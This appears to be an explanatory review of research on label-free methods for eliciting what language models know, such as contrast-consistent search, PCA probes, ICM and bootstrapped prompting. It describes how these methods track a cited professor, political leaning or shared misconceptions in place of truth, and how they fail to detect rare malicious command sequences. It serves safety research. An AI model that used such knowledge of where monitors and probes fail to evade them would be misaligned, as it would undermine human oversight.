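Few real datasets contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next used a person's opinion as the competing feature. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies, then gave a randomly chosen verdict as hers. All three methods predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

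Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for this result than human simulation. Each prompt included Alice's verdict and the label, each given as "positive" or "negative". A probe that only detected whether the two words matched would give the same result without representing anybody's beliefs.

A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never comments on the item being tested. The prompt shows her sorting short texts by topic. She sorts them correctly, except for texts about companies, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent runs gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer. This is better evidence that a label-free method can pick up a simulated person's view, but it comes from only one method,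 in about half its runs.

The last of these experiments varied the prompt without planting a competing feature. On TruthfulQA, the methods were more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Attributing the answers to a fictional professor made little difference. The instructions may have made the model represent what a careful writer would say, which would fit the hypothesis that it imitates one. Without labels, a developer would not know which prompt to choose.

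Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would avoid crude distractions like the word "Banana" but would still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of people it can simulate.

### Three departures from tidy benchmarks

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data, using Llama 3.1 models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The prompting methods gave the model no examples, examples with random labels, or examples that it had labelled itself through bootstrapping. The probing methods included contrast-consistent search, PCA and an "easy-to-hard" probe, which was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger in the hope that it would also work on harder questions. For comparison, they also ran prompts and probes with gold labels.

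#### Features more salient than truth

In the first test, each item contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and the 8-billion-parameter model had to say which was better. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three features to the items at random:

| Added feature | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer that matches one of the solutions | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
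| Unusual punctuation in one solution | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution in the past or future tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |

A method that gets 80% of the problems right without the professor would fall to 70%, a 10-point loss, if it followed the professor on a random third of all the problems and the professor was right half the time.

A model could follow the professor's opinion without imitating people in general. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so a model that tracked only the truth but couldn't check the solutions would also do well to follow a professor's opinion. The experiment deliberately broke the link between that opinion and the correct answer. The result would be more troubling if the model changed its answer on problems it could solve confidently by itself.

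The second test used a version of LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, in which accuracy was uncorrelated with whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statements were factually correct, the labels still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions in the activations.

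Lack of knowledge may explain part of this. A small model may not know whether a politician's unemployment figure is correct, but it can often recognize the statement's politics from the wording. Even so, labels unrelated to politics would be better than labels that follow it.

The third test used comments from news sites, so knowledge matters less because each comment contains everything needed to label it. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which followed the question here but not on LIAR, so the wording of a task can sometimes steer it away from a competing feature.

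#### Training sets with few or no bad examples

A developer who wants to detect rare misconduct will mostly have examples of good conduct. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They evaluated each method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5.

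When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed 0.75 was the easy-to-hard probe, which never used those sequences. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Results were already poor on balanced training sets. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute those poor results partly to competing features such as answer length.

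Results on GSM8K were more mixed. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did clearly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were wrong. The latter result is surprising because these methods subtract the average activation for each answer word. If every solution is wrong, "false" is always the correct answer, so the subtraction should remove the information about truth along with the difference between the words.

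#### Questions without a correct answer

For the final test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that are matters of value, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. They measured this as the share of the total variance that came from the mathematics scores:

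relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. Suppose half the mathematics scores are +1 and half are −1. If half the political scores are +0.2 and half are −0.2, relative confidence is 96%. If the political scores are also split evenly between +1 and −1, relative confidence is 50%.

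Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A method can also score low without distinguishing among the political claims. If it gave them all a 3, for example, its relative confidence would be only 18% because the averages are so far apart. Contrast-consistent search failed this way, by separating mathematics from politics.

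Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics but treated the political claims as ordinary questions of fact. According to Canavan and colleagues' summary, it marked all the politically liberal answers correct. Those labels are very coherent because someone who takes the liberal side on one issue usually takes it on others, so a base model can predict the next label from the pattern.

### How much this tells us about ICM

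Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. No one appears to have published a test of ICM on these datasets since. They also did not test any form of fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used for their main results.

ICM's consistency rules would probably not have helped much. Labels that always favour the professor's solution never rate response A better than response B and also B better than A, so they contain no contradictions. The political labels are consistent in the same way. ICM's search might still behave differently from bootstrapping, since it starts from only a few labels and can revisit earlier ones. It could also collapse, as it did in some attempts to reproduce ICM.

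Some of the data is artificial. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that school mathematics and political values are so different that some methods could separate them without assessing either. The computer commands have a less obvious problem. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method might separate the two by recognizing the weaker model's style.

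These failures happened even though the probing methods had help that a real developer would not have. Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of each label-free probe's scale meant "true", and chose the layer of the model where contrast-consistent search worked best on ordinary GSM8K.

The tests used an invented professor, political leaning, toxicity and formatting as the competing features. None of these is a popular misconception, which is the most important gap for the question of imitation. The experiments show that a salient feature can beat truth, but not how salient people's shared mistakes are.

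### Ensembles and easy questions

One of two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was to combine many probes, in case the most salient feature was wrong but another was right. They used up to 256 random probes or PCA components and gave each a weight. In one version, a probe got a positive weight if it agreed with the ensemble so far on most examples, and a negative weight otherwise. This kind of vote cancels differences between probes, but it strengthens a misleading feature if most of them follow it.

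The other remedy was to add questions with known answers. Some probes trained on a mixture of the contrast-consistent loss and the labelled comparisons of numbers. Some ensembles used the comparisons to set their weights, in proportion to

e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe that recognizes true comparisons between numbers with an AUROC of 0.95 gets about 90 times the weight of one at 0.5. A probe for political leaning should therefore lose most of its influence, because political leaning is unrelated to which number is larger.

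The remedies helped on only some of the tests, and no method did well across all three kinds. PCA ensembles avoided picking out political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on the news comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalization, an earlier technique for removing prominent features, but it did not appreciably improve accuracy when the prompt included a professor's answer.

Even if the second remedy fully succeeded, it would have trouble with popular misconceptions. Almost everybody knows which of two numbers is larger, so a probe for what people believe would do as well on those questions as a probe for truth. The labelled questions would have to include some that most people get wrong to distinguish the two probes.

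### When the prompt asks for somebody's view

In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, the methods often followed an unwanted viewpoint. Mahbub and colleagues deliberately used ICM to recover viewpoints. They tested it on the international survey and on questions about American politics. Each political question came with a claim such as "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as", followed by one of the possible answers.

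ICM's labels agreed with the survey results 90% of the time for Republicans and 89% for Democrats. The parties disagree on many of the questions, so the two sets of labels often have to contradict each other. ICM's labels led to 81.9% accuracy on this dataset when used as examples in a prompt, compared with 81.0% for gold labels. They also roughly matched gold labels on a task of predicting which of two responses would suit a person with particular tastes, with 78.7% accuracy compared with 79.2%.

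These results show that one base model contains several coherent viewpoints and that the same objective can recover different ones depending on the claim. Nothing in the objective marks one of them as the truth. The results do not prove that ICM produces a human simulator when the question is about truth. How most Republicans answered is itself a fact, so a truth-tracking model should report it too.

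The wording seems to have steered ICM well in the persona study but steered bootstrapping badly on LIAR. Mahbub and colleagues named the group in every item and used a larger model for their main results, and either could explain the difference. If naming the group explains it, asking for the truth might be harder than asking for a group's opinion, because writers ordinarily use the word "correct" for whatever they believe.

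ICM was less successful with political independents. Its labels matched their majority answers 76% of the time, and using those labels as examples did not significantly improve on a prompt without examples. Independents disagree with each other on many issues, so their answer to one question is less useful for predicting their answer to another. In this respect, a varied list of true facts might be more like the independents' answers than like either party's. If so, a search for coherence would find a party's views more easily than the truth.

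### Errors that coherent labels can inherit

The table lists the main systematic errors that a coherence objective could pick up from human text or the model. These errors can overlap, such as when a shared misconception is also political.

| Error | Why the labels could still be coherent | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions that people share | People who believe one often believe related ones, so each helps to predict the others | Mostly theoretical, with no direct test |
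| Political or social slant | Opinions on different issues come in familiar bundles | Bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers correct |
| Deference to a stated opinion | "The professor is right" is a simple rule that fits every label | A random endorsement cost most methods over 10 points |
| The model's own regular mistakes | The model makes them in the same way each time, so they fit its other predictions | ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors |
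| False confidence | Every item has to be true or false, even if neither is right | Confidence on political values was comparable to confidence on mathematics |

Shared misconceptions are the error most relevant to human simulation, but there is the least evidence about them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports an encouraging result from models playing people from earlier periods. A probe for what people of the period believed pointed in a direction almost unrelated to that of a probe for truth, so models can represent the two separately. But later writers have corrected many of those old beliefs, and the training data includes their corrections. It may not include corrections for mistakes that people still make. The paper also cautions that its truth probe might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

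The evidence of political slant is more direct, but the cause of the slant is uncertain. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that, among models that engage reliably with the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political views, larger instruction-tuned models tend to give left-libertarian answers when nobody assigns them a persona. Human feedback could have caused this. Canavan and colleagues set out to study models without such training, and their results suggest that pretraining text alone may be enough. However, GPT-4o mini had rewritten the political claims for their experiment and might have made the liberal ones sound more reasonable.

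Coherent examples can also reduce a slant if they come from the right viewpoint. Mahbub and colleagues had a chat model answer political questions, and another model rated, on a five-point scale, how well the answers represented each political group. Without examples, the answers scored 4.75 for Democrats and 2.80 for Republicans. With ICM's examples, they scored 4.80 and 3.88, closing more than half of the gap. But the prompt had to say whose views to represent.

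A model can make mistakes that it did not learn from people. Bootstrapping and majority voting can both reinforce these mistakes, and a developer who checked only for popular misconceptions would miss them.

False confidence may result partly from the labels that developers allow. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined 16 open models and found an internal signal for statements that are neither true nor false, distinct from the signals for true and false. A method that permits only "True" and "False" cannot use this third signal. Canavan and colleagues included the label "indeterminate" in their gold-label comparison prompts. Adding it to ICM would create a new problem, though, because marking every item "indeterminate" would be very predictable and would contradict nothing.

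### Why these failures can go unnoticed

Researchers found these failures because they already had the correct answers. Label-free methods are most useful when nobody has the answers, and then a developer has only indirect signs of success, such as the labels' coherence and the model's confidence. But labels that follow the views of a professor or a party can also be very coherent, and the model was about as confident on questions of value as on mathematics.

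Canavan and colleagues think that testing the method on an ordinary benchmark would probably make it look better than it is, because the actual task may contain a competing feature that the benchmark lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for AI systems that do research. Developers can train a system on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but to check whether it has, they need a better way to judge the difficult tasks.

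People inspecting a sample of the labels would notice some errors, such as a preference for long answers, but they would miss any misconception they share, because they would approve false labels that fit it and count correct ones as mistakes.

Rare events are also hard to test for. If one command sequence in 100 is malicious, a random sample of 100 will contain no malicious sequences about 37% of the time. A detector that calls everything safe would get a perfect score on such a sample. Canavan and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which developers use a label-free method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The first sign that the method doesn't work might be a serious failure.

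*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer that its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The study discards questions on which this answer is false, because its goal is to detect when a model contradicts something it knows. This rule is sensible for testing lie detectors, but it excludes every question on which the assistant repeats a popular misconception, and those questions help distinguish tracking the truth from imitating people.

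A developer can detect some failures without knowing the correct answers, for example by attributing the opposite answer to the professor and seeing whether the label changes. If it does, the method is following the professor, whichever solution is right. It may also be possible to remove such an influence. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the same item with different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No", or to answer "A" or "B". They found the few directions in which the activations changed and removed them from a probe. When the question changed from whether a response was safe to whether it was unsafe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.480, no better than guessing, while the corrected probe's was 0.891.

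Jang and colleagues found those directions without labels, though they trained their main probe on labelled examples. They changed how the model had to express its judgement, without introducing a competing opinion. Someone could try the same technique with the professor by changing the endorsement in the prompt while keeping the solutions fixed. It would be much harder to apply to a popular misconception, because the misconception comes from the training text and would influence every version of the prompt.
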